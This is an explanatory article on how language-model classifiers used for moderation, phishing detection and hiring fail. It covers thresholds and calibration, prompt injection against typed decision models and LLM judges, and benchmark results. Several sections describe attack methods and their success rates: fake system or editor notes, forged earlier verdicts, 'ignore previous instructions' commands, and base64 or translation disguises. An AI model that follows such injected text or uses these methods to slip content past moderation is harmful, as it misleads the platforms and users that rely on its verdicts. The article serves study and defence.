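# Failure modes of language-model classifiers: prompt injection and confident hallucination in moderation

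## How language models are used to classify text

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter, for example, labels each message "spam" or "not spam". Platforms, employers, journals and security teams now classify text with large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A company may use one to decide whether a post breaks a rule, whether an email is phishing (a fraud that poses as honest mail) or whether a job application goes forward. Meta has moved moderation work from human reviewers to language models. Two kinds of failure matter to the people affected by these decisions. In prompt injection, text inside a submission steers the model's verdict. In confident hallucination, the model returns a wrong verdict, or an invented reason for one, with high confidence.

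### From keyword lists to written policies

The oldest form of automatic moderation is the keyword list. A forum that bans gun sales can block every post containing the word "gun", but this also blocks people selling glue guns and misses a seller who writes "piece" instead. Trained classifiers came later. People label thousands of posts by hand, and an algorithm learns which patterns of words go with which label. This works better than a list, but the rule is now defined by the labelled examples. If the forum decides to allow antique firearms, someone has to relabel posts and train the classifier again.

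Language models are appealing as text classifiers mainly for two reasons. First, they take the rule as text, so a forum can change "no firearms" to "no firearms made after 1900" and the new policy applies from the next post. Second, they process the post as a whole, so "gun" counts differently beside "glue" than beside "9 mm".

Rewording a prompt does not guarantee that the model will behave differently. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sun and others in which models followed the name of an option rather than the definition the developer had attached to it. A model may therefore apply a label called "weapons" in its everyday sense, even if the definition lists exceptions.

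Keyword lists are still used alongside language models. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe for software developers, a language model sorts posts into safe, review or block, and a fixed rule overrides the model whenever a post contains contact details or a banned keyword.

### One post, from policy to verdict

Suppose the forum bans the sale of working firearms between members, and a member offers his grandfather's service pistol, with its barrel plugged, for collection only. The forum's software sends the policy and the post to the model in one request. The model returns a probability for each label, say 0.46 that the post breaks the rule and 0.54 that it does not. Ordinary code then compares the 0.46 with thresholds that the developers chose beforehand.

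TypeSafe AI, the San Francisco company behind a classification model named Jev, publishes a recipe for this step, which Li and colleagues reproduce. Text with a probability below 0.35 passes, text from 0.35 up to 0.70 goes to review, and the software blocks text at 0.70 or above, except that signs of self-harm lead to a support path. The model also answers a separate question about the severity of the possible harm on a scale, and a severity of 2 or more turns a review into a block. Under these rules the pistol post goes to a moderator, who can ask about the plugged barrel. If the severity is 2, the software removes the post without anyone asking about the barrel.

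A wrongful block can therefore come from a bad probability produced by the model or from a badly placed threshold, which is set outside the model. Similarly, in *Jev-IDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, the program around the model decides which answers become alerts.

### LLM judges and guard models

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, that a developer prompts with a policy and asks for a written verdict. *CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark from a firm that sells its own moderation models, includes a sample prompt with instructions to analyse the context and the user's real intentions, then end with a set sentence containing either SAFE or UNSAFE. Software searches the reply for that word. The method needs no training and produces a written rationale, but the program has to interpret and check the free-text reply before it can act.

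A bare word gives a threshold nothing to work on, so developers need a number. One way is to ask for it: the prompt in *General Decision Models* (2026) demands a structured reply with a probability between 0 and 1 for every option. The other way is to read the number from the model's own computation. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or a piece of a word), and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) restricts the reply to Yes or No and takes

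s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to Yes, 0.20 to No and the rest to other tokens, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This computed score can differ from the number the model writes when asked for its confidence. Li and colleagues had to rely on written numbers because the service they used to access the models did not return token probabilities. They consider written numbers weaker evidence of a model's confidence.

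LLM judges are also somewhat inconsistent. When Li and colleagues resent identical moderation requests, the five LLM judges in their study produced a different action in 4.8% to 8.6% of repeats.

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a prominent example. Most of its policy is built in, and *CircleGuardBench* shows fourteen numbered categories in its comparison, including violence, hate speech, privacy and election misinformation. The model outputs a short label, but anyone who runs it on their own machines can also read the label's probability, as with Yes and No.

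A guard model's built-in policy makes the model simple to install but limits the tasks it is good for. Li and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on a task outside its categories, detecting instructions hidden in a software tool's output. It flagged 30% of them, while every LLM judge in the study flagged at least 95%. On phishing, it flagged 52% of the fraudulent emails and 10% of the legitimate ones.

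### Typed decision models

A typed decision model answers questions that the developer defines in advance, each with a fixed set of answers. It returns a probability for each answer and writes no text. Jev is the best-known example. TypeSafe released it in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a conference organiser's profile of the company. Jev judges material that TypeSafe calls the state, which can be a string, a structured data object or a series of chat turns. There are three main types of question. A "Noul" is a yes/no question and returns the probability of yes. A "Choice" offers 2 to 255 options, and a "Score" has 2 to 10 ordered levels. One request can include many questions, and Jev answers each separately.

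With a Choice, Jev also returns a confidence. Li and colleagues give its formula as

confidence = (n · p_max − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of options and p_max the highest probability among them. With two options and a top probability of 0.90, the confidence is 0.80. The figure rescales the top probability so that an even spread gives 0 and certainty gives 1, and it adds no evidence from any other source.

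OpenAI's counterpart is the Decisions API, a programming interface to a version of its GPT-6 Luna model. OpenAI opened it as a public beta on 6 October 2026 and made it generally available on 22 October, as reported in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). A question can be a predicate (yes/no), a choice or a score, and it can include text, images and structured data, according to OpenAI's API reference. TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) gives the example of a customer's complaint about a double charge. The model assigns it to the billing department with probability 0.95 and confidence 0.93, and the developer's program routes the message automatically or sends it to a person, depending on a threshold.

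TypeSafe has not disclosed how Jev arrives at its probabilities. For models with public weights the procedure is known, and *StartLux-Decision* (2026) sets it out. The model processes the state and the question once and produces a raw score z for each option. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The developer can set the temperature, T, which is a constant. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 1, and of 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 2. The order of the options stays the same, but a post that is above a threshold of 0.75 at T = 1 falls below it at T = 2.

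Whether Jev counts as a language model is open to dispute. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes in an audit of the early evidence that TypeSafe describes it as "neither small nor an LLM". Its competitors are more clearly based on language models. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) lists Cloudflare's Clef and the independent Kev-27B as descendants of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open-weight language model, and OpenAI's version as built on GPT-6 Luna. Whatever its architecture, Jev takes in text that strangers wrote, which is what matters for the failures at issue.

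The design is attractive because it is fast and cheap. In tests by Li and colleagues, Jev took a median of 0.7 seconds, and the LLM judges took 4 to 24. But it seems to be somewhat less accurate than a prompted model. *System1-Arena* (2026) ran GPT-6 Luna both ways on the same tasks. On the safety tasks, it scored 86.5% as a prompted model and 81.0% through the Decisions API. The gap was smaller in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), where average agreement with the reference ratings was 0.56 for the prompted model and 0.53 for the decision version.

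### Counting the errors

Li and colleagues sent Jev 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests under TypeSafe's recipe, with no attack of any kind. The counts were these:

| | Flagged (review, block or support) | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 79 | 21 (false negatives) |
| 100 harmless requests | 27 (false positives) | 73 |

A false negative is harmful text that the system passes, and a false positive is harmless text that it flags. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the system flags, here 79%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 27%. Flagged items include those sent for review, so some of those 27 harmless requests may only have had to wait for a moderator.

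GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, had the same detection rate with 15 false alarms, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 caught 81 with 9 false alarms. The gap between Jev and GLM-5.2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the samples of 100 are small, and the margins of error for Jev and GPT-6 Astra overlap.

The share of a platform's flags that are correct depends on how common harmful text is, as well as on these two rates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are harmful. At Jev's rates, the system catches 79 of them but also flags 27% of the other 9,900, or 2,673 harmless posts, so only about one flag in 35 is correct. Jev would probably flag a smaller share of harmless posts in real traffic, because the harmless requests in this test were designed to resemble the harmful ones. But even at a 2% false alarm rate, it would flag 198 harmless posts along with the 79 harmful ones.

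### Moving the threshold

For example, a model might assign four harmful posts probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30 of being harmful, and four harmless posts 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.70 catches two harmful posts and flags no harmless ones. A threshold of 0.50 catches three and flags one harmless post. Catching all four requires a threshold of 0.30 or lower, and at 0.20 the system also flags a second harmless post. Lowering the threshold never reduces the number of harmful posts caught or harmless posts flagged, so with a given model the developer can only choose which kind of error to have more of.

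AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. In the example, the harmful post scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a high value does not show that the developer chose a sensible threshold, or that nine in ten posts given a 0.9 probability of being harmful are harmful, a property called calibration.

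Some systems instead keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring items. The recruitment firm Jack & Jill uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each open role and sends the top 2,000 to a second model, according to AI Engineer. TypeSafe reports that in the firm's own test, the shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, so about one in nineteen would have been dropped at the first step. The model Jev replaced, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, kept 93.9%, and the switch cut the token bill by 88%.

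### What the makers concede

According to TuttoTech, OpenAI advises developers to include a fallback option such as "other" in choice questions, for inputs that fit none of the categories. This may also prevent some refusals. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) put 168,322 questions to GPT-6 Luna Decisions, and the model refused 11.7% of them, mostly questions with randomly drawn options. A refusal includes no probabilities or explanation. The study varied and resent only one refused request, and adding a "none of the above" option was enough to get an answer. The model refused only 138 of 24,970 yes/no questions, but a moderation system still needs a rule for posts the model refuses to classify.

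*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) points out that TypeSafe publishes no results on public benchmarks and no calibration figures. TypeSafe instead offers workflow evaluations that compare Jev's answers with the average answer of two frontier models. These evaluations measure agreement with other models rather than accuracy.

The company discloses more about weaknesses. Its documentation lists nine known failure modes for Jev 1.13 but gives no measurements for them. Li and colleagues identify three that are relevant to moderation. First, Jev answers a question exactly as the developer wrote it, so a loosely worded question flags harmless text. Li and colleagues think this partly explains the 27 false alarms. Second, accuracy falls as irrelevant material accumulates in the state, which is a problem for anyone who includes a whole thread as context. Third, adversarial content in the state can change the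 answers.

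## What prompt injection means when the output is only a label

An attack through adversarial content is usually called prompt injection. Willison (2022) proposed the name in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to print a joke instead. GPT-3 printed the joke, and did so again after Goodside added a long warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

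Willison named the attack after SQL injection. If a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, the visitor can type a command instead, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by passing the username separately, so that the database never reads it as a command. Willison hoped language models could likewise have one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had both slots, and that injection still worked through the data slot. By April 2023, Willison thought a real separation "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the architecture of the time.

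His post also includes an early injection against a classifier. Some people had proposed using a second model to check whether an injection had worked on the first. Marco Buono wrote a text that targeted both models, and the second model's answer was that no injection had taken place.

Goodside typed his tricks into the prompt himself. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described attackers who never interact with the model directly, but plant text in a web page, a code library or an email and wait for someone else's application to read it. They called this indirect prompt injection, and one of their examples is an email processed by an automated spam filter. Text classifiers are almost always exposed to this kind of attack, because they apply a developer's question to text written by a stranger.

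Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the attack a formal definition. Write s for the developer's instruction, x for the data, ⊕ for joining two pieces of text and f for the model. Without an attack, the application returns

f(s ⊕ x).

The attacker inserts their own task into the data x, producing a compromised version x̃. The application now returns f(s ⊕ x̃), and the attack succeeds if the model carries out the attacker's task instead of the developer's. In the main example, a hiring manager uses software to get a yes-or-no answer on whether an applicant has at least three years of experience with PyTorch, a programming library. The applicant adds a line to the résumé telling the model to answer yes, perhaps in white text on a white background so that only the software detects it.

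This definition fits classifiers a little awkwardly. The applicant could leave the task unchanged and add a false note saying that the personnel department has already confirmed the three years. The model would still answer the manager's question, but it would defer to the note. For a classifier, prompt injection is better defined as text in the material it is judging that the model treats as an instruction or as authority over its verdict.

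### One sequence of tokens

When the forum from the earlier example sends its firearms policy and the pistol post to a language model, the software joins them into one sequence of tokens. The model computes its verdict from the whole sequence, so every token of the post can affect the probabilities. In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify this joining of texts from different sources as the root of the problem, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Of the seven chat services they tested, three followed every instruction hidden in an uploaded document and two followed none, so training seems to make a large difference to how a model treats the joined text.

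Chat models receive special tokens, called role tags, that mark whether text comes from the developer, the user, the model's own reasoning or an outside tool. The tags are meant to make the model trust some of these sources more than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested whether they have this effect inside the model in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to recognise the tag. Because the text was always the same, the probe could only learn the effect of the tags.

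They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. For passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the average probability of being reasoning was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in tags that mark text as the user's. In this model, then, the style of a passage affected the probe's reading far more than its tag did. The readings also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where it measured the most.

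Ye and colleagues studied models that write text, so applying their result to typed decision models is an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one for those built on ordinary language models, such as Cloudflare's Clef.

A request to a typed decision model puts the state in one field and the question in another, much like the interface Willison wanted. Separate fields do not guarantee separate treatment inside the model, which may still process both in a single pass, as in the *StartLux-Decision* procedure. Li and colleagues tested how much the field matters by moving a forged approval from the state into the instructions, which normally only the developer can write. The forged approval got almost no harmful requests past Jev from the state and none from the instructions, so the test cannot show whether Jev gives more weight to one field than the other.

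### From Sports to World

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Ranked but Not Stopped*. They asked GPT-6 Luna, the model behind OpenAI's Decisions API, to classify a sports article as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech, and it gave Sports a probability of 1.00. They then added one line to the end of the article, styled as a system note, stating that editors had verified the article as world news. This time the model gave World 0.80 and Sports 0.20. On a separate yes/no question asking whether the article was about world news, it gave yes a probability of 0.99.

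The added line reported a decision that editors had supposedly made. It contained no instruction, and the original text was unchanged, but the line affected the label more than the article did. A program that files articles by their most probable label would put this one under World.

Yao and colleagues call this a hijack and define the word exactly. An attacked verdict is a hijack when it is the attacker's target label and the clean verdict, the one the model gives without the injected text, was not. They drop any article that the model already gives the target label when clean, because an attack cannot move a verdict to where it already is. For a sports article and an attacker who wants World, the definition works out as follows:

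| Clean verdict | Verdict with injected text | Hijack? |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | World | Yes |
| Sports | Business | No, the verdict changed but missed the target |
| Sports at 1.00 | Sports at 0.55 | No, only the probability moved |
| Business (a mistake) | World | Yes, although the clean verdict was already wrong |
| World (a mistake) | World | Not counted |

Other studies define a successful attack differently. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks only questions that Jev answers correctly without an attack, and it counts any wrong answer as a success. This rule includes the change from Sports to Business but not the change from Business to World. Li and colleagues count harmful items that a system flags without an attack but passes under one. Success rates from these studies are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

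A verdict may also change for reasons unrelated to the injected text. When Hu and colleagues resent identical requests to Jev, 0.17% of its correct decisions flipped. The LLM judges that Li and colleagues tested acted differently on several percent of identical requests, so a single changed verdict from one of those judges is weak evidence of a hijack.

### What a fixed set of labels rules out

Most of the harms that Greshake and colleagues catalogued need a model that can write text or use tools. An injected instruction might make an email assistant forward private messages, put a fraudulent link in a summary, or spread the instruction by copying it into outgoing mail. In September 2022, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot repeated its own instructions in public when a user told it to. A typed decision model can do none of this, because it returns only probabilities for options that the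 developer listed. An LLM judge falls in between. If the software keeps only the word SAFE or UNSAFE, an attacker gains little by controlling the rest of the reply. But if moderators read the judge's rationale, injected text can influence what it says.

A model limited to a fixed set of labels can still return the wrong one. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested this with 510 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. They adapted each case so that Jev had to choose one of three actions: completing the user's task, repeating the previous tool call, or using the tool the attacker wanted. The attacker could change part of the latest tool result, but not the user's request or the list of actions. The benchmark's unaltered attack texts rarely made Jev choose the attacker's action, though they more often changed the probability of that action.

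The protection against unwanted actions therefore depends on what the labels can trigger. If "approve" on an insurance claim triggers a payment, a prompt injection that makes the model output "approve" gets the claim paid, even though the model cannot call any tools.

Restricting the output also makes attacks harder to notice. Liu and colleagues distinguish an attacker who wants a spam filter to return "non-spam" from one who wants it to write a summary. A program can catch the summary by checking whether the reply is a valid answer to the question. Yao and colleagues point out that this check cannot catch an attack that only changes the label, because the attacker's label is also a valid answer. A typed decision model can return only valid answers, so its replies never contain an odd sentence that would make a moderator suspicious.

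Hu and colleagues describe two other attacks. An attacker may try to lower the model's confidence without changing the label, so that human reviewers get a backlog of cases the service would have settled automatically. In some applications, an attacker can also inject instructions through the options, because outsiders write part of them. For example, if a shopping service asks a model to choose among products and uses the sellers' descriptions as the options, a seller can put a demand for first place in the description, and the developer's fixed list then contains the injection.

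### Jailbreaks, disguises and honest context

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a chatbot produce something its rules forbid, typically by setting up a fictional scenario in which the rules do not apply. It targets the chatbot's refusal and succeeds when the chatbot produces harmful text. Prompt injection targets the boundary between the developer's instructions and other people's text. The two overlap, and Ye and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the broader category. They count a jailbreak as prompt injection when it imitates a source with more authority, such as the developer's instructions.

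The difference between a jailbreak and an injection is easier to see with a moderation classifier, because developers often want it to detect jailbreaks. TypeSafe's recipe includes a question about whether the message is a jailbreak attempt. If a user's message tries to jailbreak the chatbot and Jev outputs "yes", Jev has classified it correctly. The same message is an injection against Jev only if some part of it pushes Jev's output towards "no". Attempts to do this can backfire. When Li and colleagues added a fake system message to harmful requests, Jev's probability for "jailbreak" rose by 0.15.

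A message with disguised spelling passes because the classifier fails to recognise what it says. A sender might replace letters with digits, use look-alike letters from another alphabet, or encode the whole message in base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits. Restoring normal spelling would remove the disguise, but it would not help with the Sports article, which was entirely in plain English. The sender can also combine the two methods by encoding an injection.

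Honest context is the hardest text to distinguish from injection because it is supposed to change the verdict. For example, the man selling his grandfather's pistol may mention that the barrel is plugged. If the policy bans working firearms, the classifier should then lower its probability of a violation. If he is lying, this is ordinary fraud that would also deceive a human moderator reading the same post, and resistance to injection would not help against it.

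Hu and colleagues separate most such cases by asking whether a careful human would give the same answer after the edit. If so, any change in the verdict is the model's error. For example, a careful moderator would change their answer after reading that the barrel is plugged, but a careful editor would not reclassify a match report because a note in it calls it world news.

The test takes some work to apply in practice. Hu and colleagues had a language model generate most of their attacks, with instructions to leave the correct answer unchanged, and then had other models review the results. Only 5,586 of the 7,802 edited questions passed review. Of the notices that impersonated an administrator, 89% passed, since a bare claim of authority seldom alters the facts. Only 43% of the edits meant to add irrelevant background passed. It seems surprisingly hard to write background that affects a model's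 answer but has no bearing on the correct one.

The test also covers attacks that are not clearly injections. Hu and colleagues inserted plausible but invalid arguments for a wrong answer, without commands or claims of authority, and these overturned nearly as many of Jev's correct decisions as outright commands did. Whether to call such arguments "prompt injection" is mostly a matter of taste, but the resulting verdicts are wrong either way, and a filter that looks for commands would miss the arguments.

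Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a stricter version of the test in *Style Over Substance*. They add a fixed piece of text before or after a chatbot's reply and leave the reply byte-for-byte identical, so that any changed verdict is the judge's error. In one condition, they put a short refusal in front of a harmful answer. Some judges then called the answer safe, which was clearly wrong because the full harmful answer was still there. But this argument holds only if the added text has no bearing on the question. Writing "satire" above a post also leaves the post unchanged, and sometimes it should change the verdict.

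### Four hard cases

Whether a satire label should count depends on the policy and the post. Suppose a forum bans false information about elections but exempts satire. A post announcing that votes will now go to the candidate with the best hat is a joke with or without the label, though the label helps readers who missed it. A post that gives a believable but wrong polling date is harmful even with a satire label, because people may act on the date. A careful moderator would treat the label as the author's claim and check it against the text. If the label alone changes the verdict on the second post from "banned" to "allowed", the verdict is an error. Li and colleagues ran a similar test, adding a sentence to phishing emails that said the email was a training example. Llama Guard 3 then passed 62% of the emails it had flagged before. These were errors, since the emails came from a collection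 of phishing messages and the added sentence did not make them less fraudulent.

Willison's blog post quotes injections to warn people about them. If a quoted instruction causes a topic classifier to label the post as cooking, the label is wrong, even though nobody was attacking. Whether an injection classifier should flag the post depends on what the label is for. A forum that wants to remove attackers should leave the post up, so a flag would be a false positive. But flagging it makes sense if the filter protects an AI agent, because the quoted instruction might work on the agent whatever Willison intended.

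The result can also depend on how the developer words the question. Li and colleagues asked their judges whether a tool's output contained an instruction that tries to change the assistant's behaviour. Read literally, Willison's post contains several such instructions, and Jev answers questions as written. If Jev flagged the post, its answer would be correct, and the mistake would be in the developer's choice of question.

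A forged earlier verdict is text in a submission that imitates the output of a previous check, for example a data field stating that a spam filter found nothing. Real systems pass such results from one step to the next, and a genuine result is useful evidence. A forged one is worthless because the submitter wrote it, but the classifier cannot tell this from the text, which may be identical to a genuine result character for character. In Li and colleagues' tests, these forgeries never got a harmful request past Jev, but some got phishing emails through. Fields that stated a verdict on the email worked better than fields that only claimed an administrator's approval.

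If a forged verdict changes a correct decision, the result is an error, because the submission's correct label hasn't changed. But a hijack can also produce a correct verdict. Suppose the system keeps flagging a harmless post, and its author adds a fake approval to get it through. This is a hijack because the verdict moves to the label the author wanted, but that label is also correct. Yao and colleagues ruled out such cases by always giving the attacker one of the three wrong topics. They can occur on a real platform, and the developer should still worry about them, since the same fake approval may get someone else's fraudulent post through.

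The remaining case is a request that states a harmless purpose. If someone asks for instructions to do something dangerous and adds that they are a researcher, the request is still the same. A changed verdict is an error unless the policy exempts researchers and someone can check the claim. In a harder case, Li and colleagues took harmful requests and added a sentence asking only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing, for a slide on recognising warning signs. GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the requests it had previously blocked, and Jev passed 9% of those it had flagged.

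Li and colleagues tested the two parts of the sentence separately to see what caused this. The teaching purpose alone had no effect on the LLM judges, while asking for a general explanation instead of instructions reproduced the whole effect. The message now asked a different, milder question, and the judges may have scored it by the answer it called for. They were probably not misled by a cover story. Neither part alone worked on Jev. Li and colleagues think Jev scores the harmful request inside the message, whatever kind of answer the message asks for.

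They conclude that passing such a message is "not necessarily a mistake". It is correct if the chatbot behind the judge explains only why people do such things, and a mistake if the chatbot also explains how. Li and colleagues recorded the judges' verdicts but not what a chatbot would have written next, so their 56% measures how often verdicts changed, and the share of those changes that were errors is unknown.

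## How often injected text changes a verdict

Published success rates for injection against classifiers range from 0% to 100%. The 56% success rate against GPT-6 Astra comes from the experiment best suited to comparing systems, because Li and colleagues sent every system the same attack texts and applied the same policy to the answers.

### Eight systems under the same attacks

The study tested Jev, five LLM judges (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM), Llama Guard 3, and Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta classifier that only looks for injections. The first task, moderation, used TypeSafe's recipe and the 200 requests described earlier. The second task was to decide whether a tool's output contained a hidden instruction, and the third was to choose between the user's task and the attacker's. The fourth was phishing detection, using emails from a public collection of 18,650 messages.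 Each condition had 100 cases, and the study took 64,478 calls. Not every system could do every task, and neither Llama Guard 3 nor Prompt Guard 2 took part in moderation.

The simplest attacks on moderation had very little effect. Li and colleagues added commands addressed to the judge, a fake approval from a safety team, and excuses such as claiming the request was for a research project or a novel. These got at most 1% of flagged requests past Jev and at most 6% past any LLM judge. Telling the judge to ignore its question did not work on any system. Because the LLM judges change their action on several percent of identical requests, most of these small effects are hard to distinguish from noise.

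Disguising the requests worked slightly better. Translating them into Chinese got 8% to 14% past each of the six judges. Encoding them in Base64 got 10% past Jev, and replacing letters with digits got 9%. In a first run, the translating model silently refused 43% of the requests, and translation seemed to work far better on the LLM judges (23% to 38%) than on Jev (8%). The gap disappeared once Li and colleagues translated all the requests.

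The table gives the share of flagged items that each attack got through.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation: commands and excuses | 0–1% | up to 6% | up to 6% | up to 6% |
| Moderation: forged approvals and verdicts | 0% | up to 9% | up to 9% | up to 9% |
| Moderation: request for a general explanation only | 9% | 56% | 54% | 15–28% |
| Phishing: two forged verdicts together | 29% | 33% | 28% | 8–11% |

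The third row is the teaching-slide request. On the GLM judges, the request for an explanation got 32% to 55% through without the teaching purpose, roughly twice as much as with it. Li and colleagues suggest that calling something training material marks the topic as harmful. They also warn against reading too much into Jev's 9%. When the message asked only for an explanation, Jev's average severity score fell from 2.53 to 2.23, close to the recipe's threshold of 2.0, so a slightly stronger sentence might have worked.

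Phishing was harder for most of the systems even without an attack. Jev caught 62 of the 100 phishing emails, GPT-6 Astra 64, GPT-5.6 Sol 61 and the GLM judges 77 to 81. Adding a data field that claimed moderation had found the email safe got 19% of Jev's 62 flagged emails through. A forged result from an earlier moderation service got 24% through, and both together got 29%, or 18 emails. The margin of error for the combined attack is wide, from 18% to 40%, because there were so few emails. Fields that only claimed an administrator's approval got 3% to 5% through.

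The largest effect in the study was on Llama Guard 3. It flagged 52 of the 100 phishing emails, but when a sentence called the email a training example, it passed 62% of those and caught only about 20. Llama Guard 3 always gives the same answer to an identical email, so none of the drop is due to chance. The training-example sentence got none of the flagged phishing past Jev and between 0% and 28% past the LLM judges. On the injection task, a similar sentence raised Prompt Guard 2's detection rate from 66% to 100%. Prompt Guard 2 was trained on injections, and Li and colleagues think it treats any sentence about the input as a sign of one.

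### Rules and judgments

Li and colleagues attribute the difference between moderation and phishing to the kind of task. In a rule-based task, the label depends on whether the text matches a listed hazard or instruction. In a judgment-based task such as phishing detection, no single cue decides the label, so the judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together. On their account, Jev resists attacks when it has a clear rule to check and is more vulnerable when it has to make an overall judgment.

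The results for forged verdicts fit this account reasonably well. Their success rate rose from 0% on moderation to 29% on phishing for Jev, and from at most 9% to 33% and 28% for the two GPT judges. It barely changed for the GLM judges. But phishing is the only judgment-based task in the study, and it differs from moderation in at least three other ways that could produce the same result.

First, the thresholds differ. Under TypeSafe's recipe, a request passes moderation only if every hazard probability is below 0.35, while an email passes the phishing check if its phishing probability is below 0.5. A forgery that lowers a probability from 0.9 to 0.45 would therefore get an email through but not a request.

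Second, the moderation recipe includes a question about whether the message is a jailbreak attempt, and the phishing task does not. An attack on moderation therefore has to hide the harm without looking like an attack. The fake system message, for example, raised Jev's jailbreak probability.

Third, few of the moderation cases were close calls. Only 5 of the 79 requests that Jev flagged were within 0.2 of the threshold on the paper's measure of distance. There is no matching figure for phishing, but Jev missed 38% of the phishing emails, so many of those it caught were probably near the threshold.

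The GPT judges also don't fit this pattern well. Their largest losses came on moderation, the rule-based task, when the message asked for a general explanation. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a judge may be right to pass such a message.

The data support only the narrower claim that forged verdicts did more damage on this phishing task than on this moderation task for three of the six judges. It is still unclear whether the need for judgment caused the difference. Running the phishing task with a threshold of 0.35 and an added question about manipulation would help settle this.

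### News topics and tool choices

Yao and colleagues, who got a classifier to label a sports article as world news, tested fifteen attacks on 200 news articles. They used five kinds of text (a command, a fake system note, a data label, a hashtag and a notice that this was a test) and placed each before the article, after it or in a separate field.

| System | Correct without attack | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|
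| open-bosun, a small open typed decision model | 78% | 54% |
| NLI encoder, a small model that tests whether one sentence follows from another | 90% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna, through the Decisions API | 84% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a general language model | 89% | 18% |
| Kimi-K3, a general open-weight language model | 88% | 15% |

These are averages over weak and strong injected texts. On a fresh set of articles, the fake editors' note alone hijacked 60% of eligible calls on GPT-6 Luna, 27% on Kimi-K3 and 21% on Qwen3.8-Flash. Yao and colleagues then added one sentence in which they called the label certain and asked for full probability, and the rate rose to 99% on GPT-6 Luna and 100% on the other two. They had written the sentence by hand without querying any model. An automated search through 840 combinations of text and position improved on it only slightly for these three models.

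None of the prompts in this study warned the model about instructions in the article, so a developer who added such a warning would probably see lower rates. But a clear task evidently doesn't protect a model on its own, since sorting news by topic is about as clear as classification tasks get, and the model was nearly certain of most of its answers when the articles had no injected text.

Yao and colleagues also ran an easy task and a harder one, with about 1,800 attacked calls on each. In the easy task, the systems classified encyclopedia entries as describing a company, an athlete, an animal or a film, and all five were right at least 96% of the time. In the harder task, they sorted questions from an online forum into four overlapping categories. Kimi-K3 was hijacked 36 times on the easy task and 337 times on the harder one, Qwen3.8-Flash 52 and 521 times, and GPT-6 Luna 739 and 801 times.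 The attack texts differed between the tasks, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that an easier task greatly reduces hijacking in some models and hardly at all in others.

The lowest rates come from the tool-choice tests by Wu and Lim. The benchmark's original attack texts made Jev choose the attacker's tool in 9 of the 510 cases, or 1.8%, and raised that tool's probability by 0.043 on average. Adding a command to ignore all previous instructions cut the successful attacks to zero.

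A program then searched 72 combinations of prefixes, suffixes and repetitions, with 24 tries per case and Jev's probabilities as feedback. A success counted only if it recurred in at least three of five fresh calls, to rule out luck. Successes rose from 9 to 18 (3.5%), and 14 of the 18 shared one attacker goal, dispatching emergency services.

The search's success depended most on how close the decision had been. It succeeded in all 13 cases where the safe action led the attacker's by no more than 0.1 before the search began, and in five of the other 497. Wu and Lim looked for this pattern after the fact, so it needs confirming, but it is consistent with the suspicion that closeness explains part of the gap between phishing and moderation.

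### Security logs

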